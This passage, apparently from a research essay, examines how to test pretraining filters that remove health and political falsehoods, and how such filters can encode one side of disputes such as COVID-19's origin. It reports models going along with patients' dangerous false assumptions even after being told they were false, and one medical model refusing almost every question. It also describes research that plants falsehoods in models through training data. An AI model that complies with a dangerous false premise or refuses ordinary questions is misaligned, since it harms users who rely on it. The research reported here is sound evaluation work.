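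An audit of removals measures precision but not recall, and recall is easy to overestimate. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 33,090 exchanges on a Reddit medical forum for cases in which a doctor corrected a patient's mistaken assumption, and found 1,103. A physician checked 60 of the exchanges the model had passed over and found one miss, which the paper describes as a false negative rate of under 2%. But at that rate, the roughly 32,000 exchanges passed over would include about 530 missed cases, so the search may have found only about two thirds of the total. This estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on a single miss, and the true number of missed cases could be anywhere from about a dozen to more than 2,500.

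A random sample of kept web pages would have the same problem, because it would contain very few myths. A more informative test is to search the kept pages for particular claims, as Jia and colleagues did with their keyword pairs, and compare the support ratio before and after filtering.

### Training matched models

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports an audit of five popular chatbots. The result is a fair warning to users, but a developer can't tell from it whether the corpus, the post-training or a web search caused the bad answers. To isolate the filter's effect, the developer has to train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, with the same size, number of training tokens and post-training.

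Tian and Rizoiu continued training a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about a capital city. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, fell by 4.39 points. A matched model trained on true statements lost almost as much, so most of the loss came from the extra training. The falsehood itself accounted for only 0.31 points, which could be chance.

For some tests, the researchers also trained a second truthful model that differed from the first only in its random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. Two such models disagree on some questions, so a filter has a clear effect only if it changes more answers than a new seed does. Training another model after removing the same amount of text at random would show whether any lost ability comes from the particular pages the filter removed or from having less text.

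Most developers could not afford to pretrain several full-sized models, so they would have to use small ones or continue pretraining from a shared checkpoint. The results may not carry over to the full-sized model, but they are better evidence than a single model's score.

### Questions that assume the myth

Ordinary medical exams are a poor way to compare the two models, because Alber and colleagues' poisoned models still did well on the usual benchmarks. Exams mostly test diagnosis and treatment as doctors learn them, and a model can pass one while still repeating the false claim that magnets relieve arthritis. Patil and colleagues recommend using such scores for coarse screening at most. Leading models also score close to the maximum on these exams, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

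Asking about the myth directly is better, but the answers depend on the wording. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia and colleagues asked four general models about their 12 health claims in two ways. When the question asked for evidence, as in "Is there any evidence that chelation therapy treats cancer?", 85% of answers denied the claim and 10% supported it. When the question presupposed the claim, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", only 54% denied it and 31% supported it. All four models denied that vaccines contain microchips when asked for evidence, but two gave technical-sounding explanations when asked how vaccines contain them.

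With 12 claims and four models, 31% is only about 15 answers. One researcher classified all the answers, and the models are old. Models with extra medical training showed a smaller difference, supporting the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that presupposed the claims. Still, a developer who asked only direct questions could easily conclude that a filter was unnecessary.

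To test models on patients' own questions, which are messier, Sambara and colleagues gave five models 100 of the forum questions in which a doctor had corrected the patient. In an example they wrote in the same style, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, stubbed toe and asks how to take out a splinter. She needs urgent care, because foot infections can quickly become serious in people with diabetes. The researchers recorded whether each answer corrected a false assumption and whether it went along with one anyway, for example by explaining how to remove the splinter. They then repeated the test after telling the models which assumptions were false.

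| Model | Corrected an assumption | Went along with it anyway | Went along with it after being told it was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

Many answers did both. Physicians looked at ten GPT-5 answers that contained a correction, and in three of them the correction made up at most 5% of the text. GPT-5 also scored the answers, but it agreed with physicians on 93% of a sample.

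The last column matters most for testing a filter. Models often helped with a dangerous plan even when they had the right information in front of them, so a filter that merely gave them better knowledge would not improve their answers much. *When helpfulness backfires* makes the related point that a model trained to be helpful may comply with a request built on a medical falsehood even if it can recall the facts. A poor result on MedRedFlag is therefore weak evidence that a filter failed, unless the matched unfiltered model scores differently.

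Some users also dispute a model's answers, which *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tests by asking a plain medical question and then challenging the answer with a false claim. The challenge comes with no source, an invented study, or invented experts and guidelines. Running this test on both models would show whether filtering makes a model more or less likely to abandon a correct answer.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests how well a falsehood planted in a model withstands challenges, such as asking the model to criticize a text that states the falsehood, telling it that its training included something false, or having a second model argue against the falsehood. One model, trained on synthetic documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. A developer who used only the criticism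 test would have missed that the model still applied the false law.

### Correct answers and wrong decisions

Tian and Rizoiu designed their capital-guessing game to measure this kind of gap. The program picks one of eight city cards based on seven yes-or-no answers, four of which should differ between the true and the false capital. One wrong answer doesn't change its pick, so the false capital wins only if the model favors it on at least two or three of those four questions. This rule partly explains why models that nearly always preferred the false capital in direct tests rarely led the program to pick it. But even when those questions are scored individually, the smallest model favored the false capital only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models.

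Counting only the planted error also understates the damage. Training on a false capital cut one model's correct picks from 88.1% to 61.7%, but raised its picks of the false capital by only 10.3 points. Most of the new mistakes were other cities, because mixing answers based on the true capital with answers based on the false one can lead the model to pick a third city.

The game can also test whether a model trained on false claims has been corrected. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the true statements about 11 capitals with false ones, then trained the model on the true statements again. The model seemed to recover fully on direct tests, preferring the true capital in 96% to 100% of comparisons. In the game, however, it picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that had never learned the false capitals picked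 the right card 88.4% of the time after the same training on true statements.

Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. Their appendix suggests that the correction broke a skill the false training had left mostly intact. Before the correction, the falsely trained models still picked the true capital in 81% to 94% of rounds. Afterwards they answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right, and picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds. They had lost the ability to use the true belief in this kind of question, rather than keeping the false one.

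This result comes from three runs of one small model, and it depends on how the researchers added the false statements. Correction worked much better when they added them beside the true ones, as happens on the web. Game accuracy then fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and comparisons with truthfully trained models were mixed. The share of false text was also very large, at about 35% of tokens for the smaller models in the main experiment. The finding is a good reason to include decisions in a test plan, but it doesn't show that correcting a health myth will damage a model's judgment.

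Leaving the false statements out of later training did not stop models from repeating them. After further training on text that never mentioned the countries, models began their answers with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Filtering only the last stage of training may therefore do little about a myth the model learned earlier.

The bushfire experiment shows how a narrow test can miss a false story that a model still repeats. Only seven of the 15 answers that mentioned arson arrests contained the false posts' figure of 183. Others contained 13, 18 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the 15. The researchers also asked how many people police had charged with lighting fires, and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true number, 24, exceeds neither. As training continued, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 of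 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Fifteen of the 22 early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which also exceeds both limits. Models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 wrong, which means that much of this error did not come from the false posts.

A similar test for health would ask the model to make a choice without mentioning the myth. For example, a user with arthritis might ask which of eight products, including a magnetic bracelet, to buy with $50. The developer could then compare how often each matched model picks the bracelet.

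### What the model learned and what it reads

All these tests should run without web access at first, because a model can repeat what it reads while answering, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. Accurate text can also hide what a model has learned. When Tian and Rizoiu supplied the correct legal categories in the prompt, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers by models trained on the false posts, though nothing in the models had changed. Asking the same questions under four conditions separates the two influences:

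| What the model gets | What a difference between the matched models would suggest |
|---|---|
| The question alone | The filter changed what the model learned |
| The question and an accurate passage | The filter changed how well the model uses good evidence |
| The question and a false passage | The filter made the model easier or harder to mislead |
| The question and live web search | The effect reaches users of the finished product |

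The third condition is where filtering might do harm, if a model that has never seen a myth is more likely to accept it. A large study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, published in February 2026, tested how models respond to false medical text. The researchers inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, chose 140 examples of misinformation from social media, and wrote short clinical scenarios. They then asked 20 models to identify anything medically wrong, according to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement.org. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the institution that led the work, gives the number of models as nine.)

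Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit posts. One note contained invented advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus. Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the two sets also differed in their claims. The Reddit posts repeated common rumors, which were probably refuted in the models' training data, while physicians had made up the advice in the notes. Familiarity could explain part of the gap, and if so, deleting both myths and refutations from the corpus would make a model more likely to accept false claims. Prompts that presented the same claim in different ways give better evidence about wording. Acceptance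 rose when the prompt included a senior clinician's endorsement of the claim, and fell by almost 20 points when the claim was presented as having many supporters.

The fourth condition tests the search engine as much as the model. Researchers at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and examined the 5,025 links in the answers. SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 23.4% of the links led to businesses selling treatments and 3.7% to government and other public institutions. The share leading to sellers ranged from 53% for Meta's Llama to 0.8% for Grok, with Claude at 4%.

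The study counted links, so it doesn't show how often the answers endorsed the clinics' claims. But it does show that chatbots can direct users to these clinics through web search, which a training filter can't prevent. About 17% of the commercial links went to clinics that offer a behavioral therapy for autism that the questions had not mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics had published pages about stem cells only to appear in search results. The large differences between chatbots suggest that developers can reduce such links by changing how their products choose sources.

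Developers can't count on users to report errors that the tests miss. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him. Only the company can see these conversations, and a user who receives a fluent but wrong answer may never connect it to later harm.

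### Signs of over-filtering

A filter that removes too much can still look good on a test that counts only false statements. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, a medical model called MediPhi accepted 0% of the false claims, but Dennstädt points out that this was only because it refused to answer almost everything. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% but was far more useful. Every test should therefore count refusals separately from correct answers.

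The test should also include questions that contain no mistake but resemble ones that do. "Can the MMR vaccine cause a fever?" shares much of its vocabulary with the myth that the vaccine causes autism, but the answer is yes. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that MedRedFlag doesn't measure whether models correct patients who have made no mistake. A model that challenged every question would do well on it.

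Medical exams can help find knowledge that the filtered model has lost, as long as the developer compares the matched models subject by subject. Rare terms may be a more sensitive test, because a filter could delete the few documents that explain a term without visibly changing an exam score. For *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia and colleagues wrote 100 questions about the shorthand in hospital notes, such as "AVSS" for "afebrile, vital signs stable". They estimate that only 12 documents in Dolma explain that abbreviation, and every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong.

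Finally, the developer can ask both models where the claim that vaccines cause autism came from, why some parents find it convincing, and what researchers found when they tested it. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote which answer can check each one for invented details. If the filtered model refuses, or can only repeat that the claim is false, the filter has probably removed refutations and history along with the myth. A worried parent who asked that model about vaccines would at best get a correct answer without the evidence for it.

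## How a filter can build one side of a dispute into a model

The tests in the previous section measure a filter against the verification standard the developer chose. If that standard treats an open question as settled, a model trained on only one side of it can still pass every test. This is the main objection to truth filters, and a decision Facebook made in 2021 illustrates it.

In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made, after consulting the WHO and other health bodies that had "debunked" the claim, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020), a company post with later additions, announced on May 26, 2021 that the removals would stop because of "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". Morris (2021) noted in *Facebook will no longer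 remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* that questions about the origin had become more pronounced in the preceding week. Nobody had proved the claim true in the meantime, but informed people had stopped treating the question as settled.

### From a label to a missing argument

Suppose a developer had applied Facebook's rule for removing posts to a pretraining corpus that spring. People would first have labeled sample pages as false if the pages said that the virus was man-made. Those labels would record what certain health bodies believed in early 2021, but they would look the same as the labels on pages about 5G, even though the evidence against the 5G claims is far stronger.

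A classifier would then learn from the labels and score millions of pages that nobody had read. Some of those pages would claim that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory that was studying it. These pages share most of their vocabulary with pages about an engineered virus, so the classifier would probably flag both, although the rule covered only claims that the virus was engineered.

The model would train on the remaining pages, which would contain many arguments for an animal origin and very few for a laboratory origin, apart from short descriptions by opponents. A user who asked where the virus came from would get the answer "from animals," stated as confidently as the answer that 5G does not cause COVID-19. The user couldn't tell that researchers had refuted the 5G claim but not the laboratory-origin claim, which a filter had merely deleted.

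Different safeguards act at different steps:

| Step | What can go wrong | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling | A provisional judgment becomes a fixed label | Narrow scope, mixed panels, published criteria |
| Classification | The filter flags claims that the labelers never considered | Narrow scope, audits by viewpoint |
| Training | The model sees only one side | Keeping disputes with attribution, appeals before the next training run |
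| Answering | The user mistakes a missing view for a refuted one | Attribution in answers, published criteria |

The result is a form of value misalignment, in which the model reflects the filter-maker's view of a dispute instead of the view its users or the public would endorse after seeing the evidence and arguments. A model that rejects the 5G myth is not misaligned in this sense just because some users believe the myth, since most of them would presumably change their minds if they examined the evidence.

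### How filters reach beyond their labels

Each available experiment covers only part of this chain. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured whose mentions seven existing filters remove. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, identified the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that four of the filters removed.

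| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words, mostly sexual | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages that Reddit users recommended | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed text about women at roughly two to three times the rate of text about men, though neither targets women. Part of the gap follows from the filters' purpose, since pornographic actor was the occupation with the most removals among Western women. Other removals look like mistakes. For example, "married to" was among the five most frequent matches for a list meant to catch hate speech. The two similarity filters, by contrast, removed more text about men.

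Stranisci and Hardmeier also cite a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues, which linked the filtering of the C4 corpus to a drop in terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. All these filters target offensive or low-quality text, so we can't infer from them what a filter for false claims would remove. But they are good evidence that a filter can reduce the amount of text about people its makers weren't thinking of.

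A slant in the remaining text can also spread to other subjects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, one with right-leaning answers and another with left-leaning answers. The answers were dry and factually defensible and never mentioned parties or politicians, so a truth filter would presumably have kept them. The models also moved right or left on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects absent from the training set.

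In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on accurate answers about food safety, written in the tone of a wellness magazine. The model then pushed back less when users expressed dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 out of 1, down from 0.74. These training sets were small and concentrated, and deleting one side of a dispute from trillions of tokens would probably have a weaker effect. Still, a filter that wrongly removes one side of a dispute might also change a model's answers to other questions.

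### Whether training for truth favors the left

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) came close to testing whether a developer can stay out of politics by sticking to facts. They trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. The four training sets covered everyday facts, science questions, facts from Wikipedia and common misconceptions, and the researchers removed the few political examples.

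The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of 12 combinations of training set and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. This lean was strong on climate, energy and labor unions, but weakened or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

Many political statements express values, so this doesn't mean that the left-leaning statements were truer. The reward models could have been responding to wording that true and left-leaning statements share. The researchers checked this with a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on just one of the four training sets, and the researchers left the cause open.

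Another possibility is that the lean was already in the base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The researchers traced such differences to the pretrained models. Fulay and colleagues built all their truth-trained reward models on Pythia, a family of models pretrained on The Pile, which contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text.

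The current version of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Tanise Ceron and colleagues, counts 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in The Pile, 2.27 in RefinedWeb, and 1.77 in Dolma 3. The overall average is about three to one, but that includes two post-training sets with ratios of 6.28 and 4.46. The study's classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the real ratios may be higher.

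These counts give little support to the idea that filtering caused the lean. Ceron and colleagues describe The Pile and RefinedWeb as the least curated of the pretraining corpora, and both lean further left than Dolma 3. (The corpora also draw on different sources, which could explain the difference.)

The same study found that models' positions on eight policy issues correlated at 0.88 on average with the positions in their training data. But the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model's positions would probably match a corpus it had never trained on almost as well. The 0.88 correlation is therefore limited evidence that models copy their corpora.

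*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goals for an AI assistant, to be helpful, honest and harmless, rest on values that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If so, a developer couldn't remove a model's left-leaning bias by choosing training facts more carefully.

How far finished models appear to lean depends heavily on the test. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that many studies make a model agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced answer. Scoring pairs of one-sided statements, as Fulay and colleagues did, has the same drawback. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a LessWrong post, repeats a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time. Without the newspaper's 30-word limit, its other instructions and its fringe questions,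 the figure fell to 15.8%.

Even so, 72.6% of those answers showed at least some preference for the left under stricter scoring. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. They perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Models therefore probably do lean moderately left, but none of this evidence links that lean to the removal of false claims.

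### What each standard would have deleted

The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. In February 2021, a WHO-led team called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". By June 2025, a WHO advisory group thought the evidence favored an animal source but could not rule out a leak. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reported in July that the release of pandemic diaries by Anthony Fauci, a leading US health official at the time, had revived the debate.

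National health bodies openly disagree about the age at which women should start having mammograms. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a mammogram every two years from age 40. England's National Health Service invites women every three years, starting at about 50. A British trial of about 160,000 women found that yearly screening from age 40 prevented roughly one death from breast cancer per 1,000 women screened. Whether that benefit is worth the false alarms, the cost and the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm is partly a value judgment.

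The table shows which claims a filter would have deleted under each standard.

| Standard | COVID-19 origin, early 2021 | COVID-19 origin, 2026 | First mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statements | "The virus was man-made" (WHO) | "The virus came from animals" (White House); nothing (WHO) | "Wait until 50" (United States); "every woman should start at 40" (England) |
| Systematic reviews and graded evidence | Nothing, since they rarely address a single past event | Nothing | Claims that screening has no benefit or no harms, but neither starting age |
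| Peer-reviewed papers | Probably any laboratory origin, because of an influential 2020 paper | Depends on which papers count | Depends on which papers count |
| Fact-checkers | "The virus was man-made" | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Expert panels | Probably "the virus leaked from a laboratory" | Nothing | The same as official statements, since panels advise both countries |

A developer who filtered by the WHO's position in 2021 and the White House's in 2026 would have deleted opposite sides of the same dispute. Removing only the claims that every standard rejects would not have helped in early 2021, because the WHO and PolitiFact both rejected the claim that the virus was man-made and no other standard had accepted it.

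The mammogram case is a clearer example of value misalignment. Suppose a 43-year-old woman asks a model whether to have a mammogram. If a filter had followed only the American or only the English advice, the model would give her one country's answer as if it were the medical consensus. She might weigh a small chance of avoiding death against the false alarms differently from either panel, but only if the model told her about both.

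### Unfiltered text also takes a side

Critics of filtering can't treat the unfiltered web as neutral. Governments publish their own accounts through state media, companies can pay for large numbers of promotional pages, and many reliable newspapers now block the crawlers that collect training data. A model learns partly from repetition, so training on an unfiltered corpus favors whoever publishes most. A developer who refuses to judge claims still ends up with a model that favors some over others, because other people have decided which claims appear most often in its training data.

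This is a strong reply, but the two choices still differ. A skewed corpus usually still contains the less popular view. In the *Layer of Truth* experiments, models still sometimes gave the rarer answer when only a tenth of their text supported it. A thorough filter could remove that tenth. It would also put one company in charge of a decision otherwise spread among millions of publishers, and if several developers shared a filter, all their models would have the same gap.

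On the other hand, a developer can publish, test and correct a filter, which nobody can do for the web as a whole. It is better to compare the specific skew in the corpus with the specific errors of the filter. Removing the myth that vaccines cause autism is unlikely to remove a view that people would endorse on reflection, because the evidence is so one-sided. But a filter that followed only one country's standard for when to start mammograms would delete reasonable advice, even if its classifier were perfectly accurate.

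### Telling bias from unevenly spread falsehood

A filter that removes more pages from one side isn't necessarily biased, because that side may make more false claims. Suppose each side of a dispute has 10,000 pages, and a filter removes 456 from side A and 278 from side B. Two very different situations could produce those totals:

| Situation | Side | False pages in corpus | False pages removed | Sound pages removed | Total removed |
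|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side A makes more false claims, and the filter is fair | A | 400 | 360 | 96 (1.0%) | 456 |
| | B | 200 | 180 | 98 (1.0%) | 278 |
| Both sides make equally many, and the filter is biased | A | 300 | 270 | 186 (1.9%) | 456 |
| | B | 300 | 270 | 8 (0.1%) | 278 |

In both situations, the filter catches 90% of the false pages on each side. The share of sound pages it removes is equal for both sides in the first situation, but more than 20 times higher for side A in the second. Reviewers can't calculate that share from the number of removals alone, so they have to label random samples of all the pages on each side, including the ones the filter kept.

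The reviewers' own bias could distort these labels. Having people from both sides judge each page without seeing where it came from helps. Hiding the source matters for AI labelers too. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave models screenshots of news articles and changed only the name or logo at the top. The outlet's identity affected one model's credibility judgments about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's evidence did.

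A developer can use a matched test to check whether a filter favors one side, without estimating how often each side is wrong. The developer puts a claim known to be true or false into two pages that differ only in which side they support, then compares the filter's scores. For example, the same false death toll could appear in one post supporting compulsory vaccination and another opposing it. A fair filter would score the two posts about equally.

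AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, used this design to test whether models doubt people with lower-status jobs. They showed models the same fact-checked claim from the same person and changed only the job, for instance from line cook to accountant. In related tests, they also varied irrelevant details, such as the person's star sign, to measure how much these shift the models' judgments.

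Post-training changed one open model from slightly lenient toward lower-status posters to slightly suspicious of them, a shift of less than one percentage point. None of seven commercial models tested in October 2026 showed such suspicion. A matched test can therefore detect small biases and can also show that a model lacks a particular one.

Testing a classifier on matched pairs of claims from each side can't detect bias in the choice of claims to check. If developers list 50 false claims from side A and five from side B, a classifier could treat every matched pair equally and still remove far more from side A. To see whether that list is fair, reviewers would have to draw a random sample of claims from both sides, check them all against the same standard, and compare the results with the developers' list.

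### What "neutral" can mean

These tests can show whether a filter treats two sides alike, but not which views deserve a place in the corpus. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), drawing on Wikipedia's policy, defines a neutral article as one that presents all significant views fairly and in proportion, doesn't exaggerate fringe ones, and doesn't state seriously contested assertions as facts. Someone still has to decide which views are significant, and the laboratory-leak hypothesis would have looked more like a fringe view in 2020 than it does now.

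Ceron and colleagues consider real political neutrality impossible in language models, because giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defenses of Nazism. They ask developers to document what is in their training data instead. Documentation would help outsiders explain a model's slant, but developers would still have to decide how to handle pages on disputed medical topics such as mammograms.

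The neutral position also depends on where and how people ask. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested models in 16 languages and found that the language of the prompt moved their neutral point about five times as much as the choice of model did. The direction of the shift varied by topic, so one correction per language would not fix it.

Developers can still use Wikipedia's definition to guide a filter, because it doesn't require a midpoint between left and right. They can ask whether informed people still disagree about a claim and whether the corpus contains their main arguments. Answering these questions also takes judgment, but reviewers can do it one dispute at a time.

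### How well the safeguards work

Narrow scope is probably the most useful safeguard because it keeps the filter from acting on disputed claims. A filter that removes only specific claims that strong evidence contradicts would keep text recommending either starting age for mammograms. The developer would have to accept that many unsupported health claims stay in the corpus.

Mixed panels make it harder for one group to impose its view through the labels, but the members may all rely on the same experts, as many people did on COVID-19 in early 2021. If the panel must be unanimous, a single dissenter could also keep a myth from being filtered out, as the CDC can when every standard has to agree.

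A panel may also split because a page is hard to interpret, even when the question itself isn't contested. Two annotators in Ceron and colleagues' study agreed closely on whether documents supported environmental protection (0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but much less on whether they supported restrictive financial policy (0.48). The panel should therefore record whether its members disagree about what a page means or about whether it is right.

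Published criteria let outsiders check the developer's judgment. Facebook had announced its rule, so journalists could report when the company dropped it. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters only in general terms. But publishing a bad rule doesn't correct it, and most chatbot users will never read the filtering policy.

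Appeals are harder to run for training data than for social media. Facebook's ban lasted 107 days, and people could post the claim again once it ended. A model pretrained during those days would have lacked the deleted pages for as long as people used it. Website owners also can't appeal if they don't know a filter removed their pages, and a company with lawyers is more likely to complain than a patient with a blog. Publishing the list of claims the filter targets and inviting objections before each pretraining run would be more practical. One successful objection could then protect every page that makes the claim.

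Of these safeguards, only keeping disputes in the training data with attribution can directly make users aware that a dispute exists. The developer still has to watch the proportions, because a model trained on a hundred pages for one view and a single page for the other may rarely include the second in its answers. But giving every view equal space would make a fringe claim look as well supported as the mainstream view.

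Attribution also works less well for a view that no recognized body has adopted yet. In early 2021, few official sources supported the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak, so a developer who kept only views with an official source would still have deleted most of the text arguing for it.

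## What governments require and what developers disclose

China tells developers to keep certain kinds of text, including false information, out of their training data. Rules in the United States, the European Union and California don't specify what to exclude, but cover how models bought by government agencies should answer or what developers must publish about their data.

### China's limits on unlawful text

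The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers public AI services and requires developers to check a random sample of each source before collecting it, and again afterwards. Developers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy information". A source can be one website, a data supplier or a whole open dataset. Developers must then filter everything they kept, for example with keywords, classifiers and human checks.

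An appendix explains how to test the result. Assessors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of text, and at least 96% must be clean. They also run software over at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that portion must pass.

A sample of 4,000 pages measures the overall rate well, with a margin of about 0.6 points when the rate is 96%. But it is too small to detect rare myths, so a corpus could pass with all of its health myths still in it. Pages supporting the 12 health claims that Jia and colleagues counted make up roughly 0.004% of Dolma, so assessors would need to read about six such samples to expect to find one.

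"Illegal and unhealthy" mainly means 29 listed risks in four groups. A fifth group applies only to services with stricter safety needs, such as medical information services, and does not count toward the 5% limit.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, pornography, spreading false and harmful information |
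| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy |
| Failing the needs of special services | 2 | Content grossly at odds with common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception" |

The first group mixes three kinds of removal. A ban on pornography requires a topic filter, and a ban on false and harmful information requires a truth filter. A ban on content that harms the national image removes one side of a dispute, because even an accurate report of an official's crimes could harm that image. The list does not define "false" or name a verification standard. It also pairs "false" with "harmful", so a developer might reasonably keep a page that is false but arguably harmless, such as one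 that recommends magnets for arthritis.

The standard also discourages developers from deleting every page about Chinese politics. Its tests include at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A model trained without pages on these subjects would probably answer badly, so developers have a reason to keep pages that give the approved account and remove those that criticize it.

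The limits have changed little since the first drafts. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* traces the 5% rule to a draft from October 2023. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the predecessor of the current standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, on February 29, 2024. The definition of unlawful text has changed more. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes a version that listed 11 illegal and nine undesirable types of information, with exaggerated headlines among the undesirable types.

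Dozens of organizations drafted the final text of the Standardization Administration of China's standard, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration process for AI services that can influence public opinion. The Georgetown University center that translated it is unsure how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

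### The American order on "woke AI"

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

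The truth-seeking principle would suit most of the disputes in the previous section, since it calls for acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is uncertain. The neutrality principle is less even-handed than its name suggests, because the only dogma it identifies is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which under the order includes concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. A developer who deleted all text defending those concepts would remove one side of several ongoing disputes.

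It is unclear whether the order covers training data. Agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which could cover the choice of training text, but both principles describe what a model produces. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the guidance on the order that the Office of Management and Budget issued on December 11, also concentrates on outputs. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, help for users, a way to report outputs that break the principles, and a summary of the model, system or data. An agency that wants more information may ask which steps in pretraining and post-training affect how factual the answers are. It may also ask about changes made to satisfy a foreign government, which would include filtering done to meet China's standard.

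The guidance lets an agency ask about a truth filter, but it neither requires nor forbids one. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. A letter from the Department of Energy (2026) shows one agency applying the guidance to new contracts.

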